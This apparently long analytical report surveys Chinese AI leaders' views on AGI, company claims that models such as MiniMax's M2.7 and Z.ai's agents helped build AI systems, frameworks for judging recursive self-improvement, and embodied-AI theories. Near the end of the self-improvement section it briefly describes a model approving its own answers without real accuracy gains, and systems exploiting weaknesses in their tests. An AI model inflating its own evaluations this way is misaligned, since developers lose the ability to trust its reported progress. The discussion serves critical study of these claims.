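Richard Bian runs product operations for the Ling models at Ant, the Alibaba affiliate that owns the payment service Alipay. In ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab’s Product Lead Thinks AGI is “Inevitable”*, published in October 2026, he agrees with Wu that AGI is inevitable but thinks nobody knows what it will look like. He compares AI researchers to 15th-century sailors who set out for India with no idea what they would meet.

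### Tencent and the "second half"

Yao Shunyu worked on agents at OpenAI before he moved to Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, in late 2025. At a Tencent event in Beijing on 5 June 2026, he said his "personal goal" was for China to have a long-term AGI organisation. NDTV, quoting CNBC, reports that he thought such an organisation would need basic research, product development and work at the frontier.

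Yao did not say when he expected AGI, and it is unclear whether he meant a team inside Tencent or something new. The audience may have influenced his wording, because local authorities co-hosted the event and senior Beijing officials took part, and both could help such an organisation.

Most of Yao's conversation with Dowson Tong, head of Tencent's cloud business, was more practical. In Sinica Podcast's transcript, *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026), Yao divides the history of AI into two halves. Researchers spent the first half looking for methods that worked. Now they have a universal hammer, he says, and the hard part is choosing what to hit with it. He joined Tencent largely because it has many products and therefore many problems to solve. An agent can't order lunch, for example, unless it has access to a food delivery service.

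He also thought that companies would increasingly compete on context, the background information a model receives about a person or business. According to ChinaTalk, he had made the same point in January at AGI-Next, the industry summit where Alibaba's technical lead for Qwen also spoke. NDTV reports that Yao saw a possible Chinese advantage in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

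The Korean OhmyNews column *AGI로 가는 길, 텐센트와 딥시크의 공동노선* (2026) argues that Yao and Liang are taking the same route to AGI. Both put language and agents first and treat images and sound as extra senses for a language model. But they seem to disagree about how much remains to be discovered. Yao called today's methods highly mature, whereas Liang, who thinks AGI requires continual learning, told investors that nobody had made it work.

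Sources give two explanations for why Tencent closed its AI Lab in March 2026, after nearly a decade. China Internet Watch's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat* (2026) interprets the closure as a shift from research toward commercial products. It concludes that Tencent no longer wants to build China's smartest model and will instead make other companies' agents depend on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion users. OhmyNews treats the closure as part of a plan to put all of Tencent's model research under Yao, who took charge of a merged department in July.

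Later events fit the second explanation better. In November Tencent released Hy4, a model with 770 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as the previous version, and said that the next one would be larger. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* also reports that Tencent's capital spending had risen 176 percent from a year earlier, to 52.8 billion yuan. Tencent admitted that Hy4 trailed the best closed models in several areas, including model self-improvement. Companies rarely volunteer such weaknesses, so the admission is probably accurate.

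### ByteDance's Seed group

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, works on AGI through its Seed research group. In January 2025 the group started a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research. According to NDTV, Wu Yonghui, a former research vice president at Google DeepMind, began leading Seed's research soon afterwards. ByteDance researchers have since co-authored a paper on recursive self-improvement.

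ByteDance is evidently willing to pay for research that may take years to produce anything it can sell. That spending doesn't show how its leaders define AGI, or whether they would favour it over popular apps if they had to choose. Doubao alone had more than 340 million monthly users by June 2026, according to China Internet Watch, and they use computing power that researchers might want.

In 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu Ao, a former member of Seed, calls recursive self-improvement a point where several lines of research meet, but still a gimmick. Qu says agents can now read code, change it, run it and try again for long periods, so parts of the loop work, but not the whole loop. Although Qu no longer speaks for ByteDance, the opinion is useful because Qu researches agents that carry out experiments themselves and would have more to gain from exaggerating the progress.

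### Wang Jian's objection to the labels

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud, rejected the terms AGI and ASI two months before Wu based a road map on them. "AI is AI", he told Bloomberg in July 2025, according to Benzinga's *Alibaba Cloud Pioneer Says He Doesn't Like AGI, ASI Classifications*. He accepted that AI would become more capable but saw no separate stages, and compared its development to a person's education from kindergarten to a PhD.

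Wang objects to dividing progress into categories, which doesn't conflict with Wu's prediction that AI will surpass people but does weaken claims about the moment when AGI "arrives". Liang similarly told investors that AGI had no critical point. Wu's own use of the term illustrates the problem, since he described AGI as a future achievement in September 2025 and apparently as a present one in November.

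But gradual change can still have important thresholds. A PhD student can do original research that a kindergarten pupil can't, even though no single day of school made the difference. Laboratories and governments would want to know when a model could design its successor without help, whether or not they called it AGI. Wang's argument is a good reason to test models for particular abilities instead of arguing over whether they count as AGI, but it is no reason to think those abilities won't matter.

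Wang also told Bloomberg that robotics is a separate field for which AI provides a new engine. This view differs from that of people who think AGI needs a body.

### Huawei and Baidu

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told student programmers and their coaches in November 2025 that Americans were exploring AGI and ASI, while China was concentrating on using AI in industry and agriculture. That focus is close to the government's AI Plus policy and suits Huawei, which sells equipment and software to industrial customers.

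The contrast oversimplifies the position of Chinese companies. Wu had announced Alibaba's pursuit of ASI only two months earlier, and DeepSeek had been calling AGI its goal since 2023. Huawei has allotted chips to DeepSeek, so it can make money from the pursuit of AGI whatever Ren thinks of it.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, is the only one of these executives known for giving a timeline. At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that AGI, which he defined as AI as smart as a person, was more than ten years away. He also worried that the technology was improving too slowly.

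Li made that forecast before companies had released models that reason at length or agents that work for hours, so it is poor evidence of what he or Baidu expects in 2026. In November 2025 Baidu launched Famou, an agent it described as self-evolving. Famou repeatedly generates and tests solutions to problems in areas such as logistics, keeping the better ones. This improves the solution, as when a chatbot corrects a sum, but doesn't require the underlying model to change.

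Li's old forecast is the only timeline for AGI or ASI in the table.

| Company | Speaker | Date | Stated goal or position | Timeline | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | September 2025 | AGI, then ASI | None | Developers and cloud customers |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | September 2026 | ASI, and machine thinking on a vast scale | None for ASI; 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 | Developers and cloud customers |
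| Alibaba Cloud | Wang Jian | July 2025 | More capable AI, without the labels AGI and ASI | None | Bloomberg's viewers |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu | June 2026 | A long-term AGI organisation in China | None | Cloud customers and Beijing officials |
| ByteDance | Seed group | January 2025 | Long-term AGI research | None | Researchers and possible recruits |
| Huawei | Ren Zhengfei | November 2025 | AI for industry and agriculture | None | Student programmers and coaches |
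| Baidu | Robin Li | May 2024 | A forecast, with no AGI goal | More than ten years | Technology conference in Paris |

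## Company claims that AI helps build its successors

Two Chinese start-ups published detailed accounts in 2026 of their own models helping to build AI. In March MiniMax described how its M2.7 model spent more than 100 rounds revising the software around a model. In September Z.ai described an agent that helped triple the capacity of the system that runs another Z.ai model. The models did useful engineering work in both cases, but neither company showed that this work made the next round of improvement faster, as recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires. Z.ai's founder acknowledged that full RSI was still far off.

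### How to tell whether an improvement is recursive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, warns that greater use of AI in research is not enough to demonstrate recursive self-improvement (RSI). It also notes that RSI does not require one program to rewrite its own code. Researchers, agents and automated tests could form the loop together, so a claim of RSI can still be valid when people are involved, but the company should specify what those people do.

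It helps to ask of each claim whether the gain lasts beyond the task, whether the next model or system inherits it, and whether it makes the next round of improvement faster or larger. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence about robots in much the same order. Suppose an agent finds a better way to search a company's code. If it loses the method when the task ends, the gain hasn't lasted. If engineers save the method and give it to next year's agent, the successor inherits it. The process is recursive if next year's agent then finds more improvements faster than this year's did.

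That last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a product can keep improving while the method of improving it stays the same. For example, a cook can improve a recipe every week without getting faster at improving recipes.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" that would separate the two. Researchers give an older and a newer version of the improvement process the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. MiniMax could let its old research agent and its new one each spend a week improving a copy of the same model. If the new agent's model did better on tasks that neither agent had seen, the new agent would be the better improver. To show that the gains compound, MiniMax would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows.

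Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' sample that claimed a better improvement process, only four ran this test by comparing the old and new versions on equal terms. The lack of such evidence at MiniMax and Z.ai is therefore common in the field, not specific to Chinese companies.

### MiniMax's 100 rounds

MiniMax asked M2.7 to improve how well a model wrote code inside one of the company's scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", which MiniMax (2026) published on 18 March, reports that M2.7 made the improvements over the 100 rounds without human help.

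In each round, M2.7 read the records of failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran a set of tests, compared the results with the earlier ones, and either kept the change or reversed it. For example, if the records showed that the model had fixed a bug in one file but missed the same bug in three others, M2.7 could add an instruction to search the other files after every fix, and keep it if the score went up.

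That instruction is one of the improvements M2.7 found. M2.7 also added a way to detect when the model was stuck in a loop, and searched for the best combination of sampling settings, which control how much a model varies and repeats its words. None of these changes altered the model's parameters.

MiniMax claims that the rounds improved performance on its internal evaluation sets by 30 percent. It does not specify whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. A model that had solved 40 out of 100 tasks would now solve 52 if the gain is relative, or 70 if it is in percentage points.

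It is also unclear whether M2.7 chose its changes using the same tasks on which MiniMax measured the final gain. Scores vary a little by chance, so a process that keeps every change that scores higher will keep some that did so only by chance. Over 100 rounds, this could account for part of the 30 percent gain. The usual remedy is to measure the result on tasks that were not used to choose the changes. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' sample that describe their own systems as RSI, 60 percent reported doing this.

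### M2.7's share of the research work

MiniMax's other well-known figure is that M2.7 can handle 30 to 50 percent of a workflow in the company's reinforcement learning team, which trains models by rewarding good results. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026), citing a company statement, limits the figure to "certain" research and development scenarios. The figure does not mean that M2.7 did up to half the work of building itself.

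A researcher in this team first discusses an experiment idea with the agent. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares data and starts the experiment. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause of any failure, corrects the code and runs quick checks. People still make the critical decisions. MiniMax says such work might previously have needed researchers from several teams.

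MiniMax does not explain what it counted to get 30 to 50 percent. If the figure refers to working hours, the same researchers could do about 1.4 times as much work at 30 percent and twice as much at 50 percent. The gain would be smaller if they spend much of their time waiting for training runs to finish. The company also gives no comparable figure for its previous model, M2.5, so readers can't tell whether the share is rising.

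MiniMax also had M2.7 compete in 22 machine learning competitions from an OpenAI benchmark. The model had 24 hours to train and improve its entries, and after each round it wrote notes and criticized its own work to guide the next. Over three trials it won medals in an average of about two thirds of the competitions, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and level with Gemini 3.1. The results were consistent across trials, since the best brought 15 medals and the other two must have brought about 29 between them.

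This test is better evidence than the 100 rounds because MiniMax did not design the competitions and ran the process more than once. But M2.7 was training small models, each of which fits on a single graphics chip, to solve problems set by other people. The test shows that M2.7 can do many of the jobs involved in building a model, but it does not show that M2.7 can build a better version of itself.

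MiniMax expects self-evolution to gradually become fully autonomous, with no human involvement in preparing data, training or evaluation. Its current claims resemble those of other laboratories. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to find bugs in the model's own training and manage its deployment. Liang Wenfeng has told investors that DeepSeek's models help its researchers in a similar way.

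According to VentureBeat, M2.7 was proprietary at launch, but MiniMax has since released the weights. Outsiders can test the model, but they would need the internal scaffold and evaluation sets to repeat the 100 rounds.

### Z.ai's agent and 100,000 Chinese chips

On 17 September Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, wrote that an agent using the company's GLM-5.3 model had worked on the serving system for a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash. A serving system is the software and chips that run a finished model for users. Within two weeks of first running on Chinese-made AI chips, GLM-5.3-Flash was handling all its traffic on them, and the system's throughput, the amount of work it completes in a given time, had risen 3.2-fold. Wallstreetcn's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* puts the number of chips at more than 100,000.

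Reports differ on how much of this the agent did. The business outlet Yicai reports that Tang credited the agent with most of the work. Eastmoney's *智谱GLM公开国内大模型首个RSI实践* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the agent completed the design, debugging and optimisation of the whole system. Wallstreetcn's account, the most detailed and cautious, says the agent analysed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and made part of the code changes. It describes Z.ai's team, not the agent alone, choosing the main methods, such as recalculating some data instead of storing it because the chips were short of memory.

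People also built the tools that made the agent useful. A monitoring system can show an agent that throughput has dropped by 20 percent, but not where the problem is. An experienced engineer would know when to check a timeline of the computation, when to test one small part alone and which outputs to compare. Z.ai turned this knowledge into checks that the agent could run, and Tang considered them a bigger breakthrough than the extra speed.

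Using these checks, the agent found a mistake in how the system handled very long texts. The system splits such a text into pieces and merges the results, and small rounding errors were building up as the text got longer. The agent traced the errors to the merging step by comparing the results of different ways of doing the calculation. Flash Linear Attention, an open-source project, now includes the fix. The code confirms that the problem was real, but not how much help the agent had.

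In another case, moving data between chips added more than 30 percent to the running time in some situations. This should have run alongside other work, but the agent found that a lock in the software was making the transfer wait.

The 3.2-fold increase reflects the whole project, including the engineers' work. The starting point was also low, because the system had only just begun to run on unfamiliar chips with immature software. Z.ai did not compare the result with what its engineers could have done in two weeks without the agent. Still, the improvement was useful in practice. Wallstreetcn reports that the cost per token approached that of mainstream Nvidia systems, and that the model processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days when Z.ai released it under another name.

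Z.ai also reported a 1.71-fold speedup of a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This is a much narrower measure. If that operation took a fifth of the total running time, the speedup would cut the total by only about 8 percent.

### What Z.ai says about RSI

Tang said that full RSI was still far away, but that a minimal loop had begun to run, in which "the model optimises the system and the system serves the model". Some headlines left out this caveat. Wallstreetcn called the work Z.ai's "first RSI result" in its headline, and Eastmoney presented it as the first RSI case that a Chinese model company had put into production.

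The loop could help Z.ai improve its models, because a faster serving system lets the same chips run more copies of the agent, which can then do more engineering. But the agent's work on the serving system did not change GLM-5.3 itself, and once the software nears the chips' limits, further progress would have to come from better chips or a better model.

Tang said the work could also contribute to a successor. The checks that Z.ai built for its agent provide tasks with verifiable answers, which the company needs to train its next model. For example, once an agent had fixed the rounding error, a later model could practise on the same problem. Tang said that every completed task could be used this way, but did not say that Z.ai had already trained a better model by doing so.

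Z.ai's account of how it trained GLM-5.3 comes closer to RSI. SiliconANGLE reports that agents created practice environments based on real software projects and wrote programming exercises for them. A separate "judge agent" checked that each exercise had a solution before GLM-5.3 attempted it. Z.ai's engineers also automated part of the scoring that guides a model as it learns. In this case, AI affected the parameters of a new model. The evidence of recursion would be stronger if GLM-5.3 could then write more effective exercises for training its successor.

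### Three billion dollars for models and self-training

On 13 September, four days before Tang's post, Z.ai said it would spend about 60 percent of the net proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising round on its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is a little under US$3 billion after the costs of the round. Z.ai did not say how it would divide the money between the two. Training a large model is expensive, so the self-training system's share could be small.

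The word "fully" goes well beyond anything Z.ai has described so far. In September, people still chose the goals, built the checks and shared the engineering with the agent, so the phrase is best read as an aim. But Z.ai has told investors how it will use their money, which is a firmer commitment than describing a vision at a conference, and those investors can later ask what the system has produced.

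The announcement came the same weekend that the heads of three American companies called for slower development, but it was not a reply to them, because a funding round of that size takes longer than a weekend to arrange. That Monday, Yicai reported a sharp fall in the shares of Hong Kong's two leading model companies and linked it to new fundraising and signals of a slowdown abroad. Z.ai therefore had a reason to reassure its shareholders when Tang wrote about the agent that Thursday. This makes his statement that RSI was still far away more credible.

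### "The Last AI Built by Humans"

The same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, which presents a scale for judging a system's progress towards RSI. The paper has 35 authors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori*.

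The scale has five levels. At the first, AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It might write 1,000 programming exercises as instructed and then train on them. At the second level, it chooses how to improve, and might choose a different kind of exercise. At the third and fourth levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. A coding model might detect that it does badly on old banking software and look for examples to learn from. At the fifth level, AI keeps refining the methods by which it improves AI.

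The paper predicts that progress will vary by field. Software engineering offers a fairly clear path, but robotics and scientific discovery are harder. The paper gives no date for recursive self-improvement.

They also say developers would need verified test environments to make sure each update was safe and beneficial before deploying it. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* adds that people would have to check that successive improvements were meaningful, and that scientists would need a reliable way to tell whether a system was getting more capable or exploiting weaknesses in its tests.

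Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. If a system like that approved its own updates, its developers might think it was steadily improving when it wasn't. No company has to follow the conditions that Chen and colleagues recommend.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* is a research paper that classifies systems. It presents its authors' views, not their employers', and doesn't commit ByteDance or the Shanghai laboratory to a budget or a product. CNA's headline makes it sound more like a programme by calling it a "five-stage plan". The paper shows that people at major Chinese institutions take RSI seriously and that their employers let them publish on it. Opinions among such researchers differ, however, and Qu Ao, who used to work in ByteDance's Seed research group, thinks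 RSI is still a gimmick.

Live Science interviewed two critics. One of them, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called it "nonsense" to think that AI would start producing better and better AI by itself. He said that computer systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that doing the research that leads to a more powerful successor is much harder. He thinks an AI would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

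Bentley is right that running a loop many times is not evidence of RSI. But his conditions are too strict if RSI can include people, because engineers could build the chips and run the real-world tests while AI did more of the research. His demand for real-world testing resembles a view Qian finds common among Chinese scientists, who doubt that software alone will be enough.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, found the paper useful for understanding the technical problems and risks but did not consider it a practical road map. She added that responsibility would pass from people to AI gradually, so there might never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. This is a fair objection to the paper's title but not to its five levels, which also describe a gradual handover.

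The resources required may be the more immediate obstacle. The paper acknowledges that self-improvement would be pointless if developing and testing each new model used more resources than the improvement was worth.

### Where MiniMax and Z.ai stand

The lower levels differ mainly in who chooses the next change, a question the newsletter Turing Post also asks about self-improving AI. M2.7 chose the changes to the scaffold, so in that respect its 100 rounds belong on the second level. But MiniMax set the goal, and the six steps resemble a procedure that engineers designed, which is typical of the first level. Z.ai's agent likewise looked for problems and proposed solutions within a project that people directed.

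| Claim | Does the gain last? | Does a successor inherit it? | Does it speed up the next round? | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax: 100 rounds on a scaffold | Yes, if engineers keep the new code and settings | Possibly; MiniMax reports no example | Not tested | First to second |
| MiniMax: agent in the research team | Yes, as a tool for daily work | Yes, it helps to produce later models | Plausible, but no comparison with earlier models | First |
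| Z.ai: serving system | Yes, it handles real traffic | Partly, if later models use the same chips | Plausible, but not measured | First to second |
| Z.ai: exercises for training GLM-5.3 | Yes, in the model's parameters | Yes, GLM-5.3 learned from them | Not measured | First |

These placements could be one level too low. MiniMax also describes a harness that collects its own feedback, builds its own tests and revises its own design and memory. A system that chooses what to learn from would belong on a higher level, and one that got better at revising itself would be close to the fifth level. MiniMax calls this process recursive, but it reports results only from the 100 rounds, which don't include a swap test.

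*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, shows how a developer can make such a claim more precisely. It places its own system on the first three of the five levels and states that it does not claim the fifth. It counts a gain as self-improvement only where there is a comparison to measure it against. The paper also says that software researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for loops that leave the model unchanged and improve something outside it, such as its instructions or tools. MiniMax's 100 rounds would count as recursive self-improvement in that looser sense.

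### Other Chinese claims

The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes an earlier case. In one of Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.1 spent more than 600 rounds speeding up a database and reached 21,500 searches a second. It changed its approach several times without being told to. The previous best was 3,547, by Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude had only 50 rounds, so the comparison was unequal. The test made a database faster but did not improve any later model.

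The 33 cycles Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max come closer to recursive self-improvement because they include preparing training data. But the number of cycles doesn't show whether the process improved. To show that, Alibaba would need to report how much the model gained in later cycles compared with early ones, using the same amount of computing power.

Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's work on AI models, told a forum in Beijing in March that self-evolution was becoming a near-term priority and shortened an earlier estimate of three to five years, according to SendTech Times' *China’s AI Labs Turn Self-Improving Models Into A Chip-Efficiency Test*.

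Other work in China aims to get more out of Chinese chips. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a research organisation, released AscendGYM, a set of tests for AI that writes kernels for Huawei's processors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American competitor Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 482* that it will help China do "its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Faster kernels would make Huawei's chips more useful to companies that can't buy the best American ones, but AscendGYM only measures how well an AI writes them.

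University researchers have reported gains in model design. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, invents variations on AI models, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. Its design for one component, the attention mechanism, raised the score on a standard benchmark by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. These figures measure the size of the gain, not its speed, although New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* interprets them as the system improving itself nearly three times faster. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas, and described the system as an efficient collaborator.

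## The view that AGI must learn from the physical world

Many senior Chinese scientists doubt that AI can reach AGI just by writing better software. They think it must also act in the physical world and learn from what happens. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, holds a version of this view, and so do the heads of several state-backed laboratories. Some of China's AI start-ups use similar language, but in 2026 the best-known ones put much more effort into agents that write code.

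### The physical feedback loop

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described the idea in an interview shortly before the company listed its shares. In Chan's translation, which Qian quotes, Zhang Peng starts with a "brain" that can handle language, images and judgements about its physical surroundings. Developers then give it "hands and feet". The system uses a world model to predict what will happen, acts, and treats the result as a signal to "learn again, and modify my model".

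Suppose a robot washing dishes picks up a wet glass. Its world model predicts from the camera image that a light grip will hold it. The glass slips, and sensors in the robot's fingers record the movement. The system then changes its parameters so that next time it predicts the slip and grips harder. A language model's training data may include thousands of warnings about wet glasses, but the model couldn't work out from them how hard to grip this one.

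In the coding loop, an AI system writes software for training or running a model, tests it and keeps what works. Feedback is quick because a computer can check the result. According to the investment platform Longport, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told an industry summit in January 2026 that models can explore by themselves in fields with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

Robots that learn through physical practice are limited by how long each attempt takes. If lifting a glass took 30 seconds, one robot working without a break could make 2,880 attempts a day, and 300 robots could make 864,000. Some Chinese local governments have nevertheless paid for "boot camps" where, Qian reports, hundreds of robots practise real tasks, partly under human remote control.

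Learning from the physical world is also not recursive self-improvement in itself, since a robot that gets better at washing dishes does not get better at designing its successor. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed a more ambitious "self-evolving embodied AI", which would update its memory, goals, physical abilities and underlying model as it gained experience. Even this would not be recursive unless the gains compounded.

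### How much each scientist thinks a body matters

Zheng's own writing is more cautious than summaries of it suggest. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), submitted less than three months after the Politburo session, describes a closed loop of perception, cognition, decision and action. It argues that a system trained on a fixed set of data copes badly with anything outside it. For example, an image classifier may fail to recognise an object missing from its training pictures, whereas a robot could pick the object up, turn it over and adjust.

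Zheng and his co-authors want to keep large models and combine them with embodied AI, which they call "one of the effective ways" (有效途径之一) to reach general AI. In the Chinese abstract, they describe embodied AI by itself as "one of the key paths" to the goals of AI research. The English abstract has "a dominant way" instead, which overstates their confidence.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who began studying AI in 1978, gives the body a more basic role. By Qian's account, he thinks genuine intelligence emerges only when an agent can perceive the world, act on it and learn from the results. He expects three stages toward AGI. First language models interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI's Next Leap* (2024) sums up his interest as a move from "say it" to "do it".

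Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction in the final stage of AGI development. A laboratory that followed either man's order would therefore still start with language models and software agents, much as an American laboratory would.

In 2023, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao called "embodied AGI" the field's next challenge, according to an article that the robot maker AgiBot reposted that year. But Qian reports that Yao expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots.

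The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, most emphasizes the predictive part of the loop. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, says in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* that AGI requires both the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and interaction with the surrounding world. He compares the Transformer to an organism's DNA and says intelligence develops gradually through that interaction.

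BAAI forecast that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. That June its director, Wang Zhongyuan, told a conference that the lack of a general world model was still the core bottleneck for embodied AI, as China Securities Journal (2026) reported. BAAI released two models to help address this, including a robot "brain" based on predicting physical states. Wang admitted that robots still adapted poorly to new settings and struggled with multiple tasks, and that household robots would take a long time to mature.

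An embodied agent can have a simulated body instead of a robotic one. Zhu Song-chun, the director of BIGAI, explained in an interview published by Geopolitechs that his institute's virtual girl, Tong Tong, began in a simulated room with a few toys on a desk. The researchers then added space to walk, an apartment with a washing machine, a family with parents and a little brother, and eventually a town. One task in the town was to find out who was responsible for a stray cat. Zhu regards this gradual growth as the way to AGI, and he wants the agent to develop values as well as skills. A simulation is cheaper and safer than a house full of robots, but it contains only the physics and behaviour that its designers put in.

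Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan that has built a "large-scale social simulator". *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as a test bed for AI that advances toward AGI by learning from use. The paper gives good evidence that the developers talk about AGI and that AI services are spreading. One Wuhan computing centre reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. But the uses Zhu gives for the simulator include managing very large cities and monitoring population flow. Neither those uses nor the number of customers shows that the AI becomes generally more capable as more people use it.

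These positions overlap less than Qian's account of a shared "architecture" suggests. Qian's description of the loop draws partly on people who endorse only one part of it. For example, MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, says AGI must be multimodal, but a model can handle pictures and sound without controlling a robot. Qian acknowledges that China has no single agreed path to AGI.

### Do scarce chips explain the theory?

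Qian argues that the theory suits China's circumstances. The shortage of advanced chips would be a central obstacle if AGI depended mainly on automating AI research. If it depended instead on robots and the data they collect, China could benefit from its factories and its large-scale deployment of machines, and would have more time to improve its chips. According to Qian, limited compute, the government's interest in applications and sincere scientific belief have probably reinforced one another, though Qian doesn't claim that scientists invented the theory to excuse the chip shortage.

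The part of the explanation about manufacturing is plausible. People in the industry told China Securities Journal that Chinese robot hardware had greatly improved, and robots now working in factories and warehouses are collecting data on real tasks. Zheng and his colleagues also count sensors in Chinese factories, vehicles and hospitals as a national advantage.

The part of the argument about chips is weaker, because robots need large models too and so might not save computing power. Zheng's paper describes training these models on clusters of thousands of high-end graphics chips, then shrinking them enough to run quickly on the small computer inside a robot. *The Grail Quest*, by the Chinese philosophers Xue and Liu, goes further and argues that the pursuit of embodied AGI has worsened the escalation in computing power.

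Physical data is also harder to get than the argument implies. Zheng and colleagues write that raw data is plentiful, but the high-quality recordings that robots learn from are severely scarce. A factory may record the temperature of every machine without recording how a worker's fingers fit a cable. Zheng and colleagues also write that Chinese institutions and companies do not share their data. *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* (Hao, Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review by researchers at Tianjin University, likewise lists the difficulty of collecting good data among the field's severe challenges.

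The theory is also much older than the chip shortage. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s. Zheng's paper traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and to later Western roboticists such as Rodney Brooks. Scarce chips could still have made it more popular in China.

The scientists' careers may explain their view as much as China's supply of chips does. Zheng and Zhu both specialise in computer vision, and ChinaTalk notes Zheng's growing involvement in robotics. Researchers who have spent decades studying how machines see and move would probably find language models incomplete wherever they worked.

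### What the companies are building

Qian's explanation fits DeepSeek least well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, sees compute as China's main gap, so he has as much reason as anyone to prefer a theory in which compute matters less. Yet he puts robots last among the steps to AGI and won't work on world models. Zhang Bo, by contrast, thinks AI must learn from the physical world before it can be generally intelligent. No one has yet run an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

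Z.ai's leaders have not always tied AGI to the physical world. Tang has argued that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", according to Hannas and colleagues, and Zhang Peng gave the clearest description of the physical loop. But in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng divided the path to AGI into five levels that do not include robots: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He thought current models were somewhere in the middle of the self-learning level and said Z.ai had recently focused on coding.

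Tang's plans for 2026 were similar. In July he told employees in an internal letter that Z.ai would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial results. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists his four technical priorities, which do not include robots: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". This list is a better guide to what Z.ai will build than Zhang Peng's description of an ideal loop, especially because Zhang was about to sell shares when he gave it.

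Qian reports that Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot were also expanding their work on coding agents, and that MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. That figure doesn't measure how much of the research AI did. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, without using a robot.

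Qian anticipates this objection and argues that automating software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. That is true, but it means the physical theory poorly predicts where the start-ups spend their money. The theory fits the professors and some of the state-backed laboratories better.

Some company leaders make the same case as the scientists. Alibaba's Eddie Wu wants models to learn from raw physical data as well as human writing. Xu Li, chief executive of the computer vision company SenseTime, said in the company's *A Decade of AI Evolution* that human intelligence grew out of exploring the world, while machines had relied on a limited body of human knowledge. His co-founder Wang Xiaogang told an interviewer that robots would never understand the physical world "by reading articles or looking at pictures", as Zhang (2026) reported for TMTPost. Wang also chairs a robotics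 company, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He thinks robots should learn from how people handle their surroundings, which would add human activity to the data robots get from their own trial and error.

Companies outside China are also interested in physical AI. Qian notes that Google DeepMind and the American start-up World Labs are building world models. Zheng's paper discusses Google's RT-2, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Qian says Chinese researchers treat such work as part of a path to AGI that ends in physical interaction, while American laboratories treat it as one project among several. On that account, the two countries differ in emphasis, and American companies could also benefit if AGI does turn out to require learning from the physical world.

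Even supporters of this view expect slow progress. Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, thinks physical AI is about five years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's in language, according to Yicai Global's *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*. The five-level paper on self-improvement also rates robotics as harder than software engineering.

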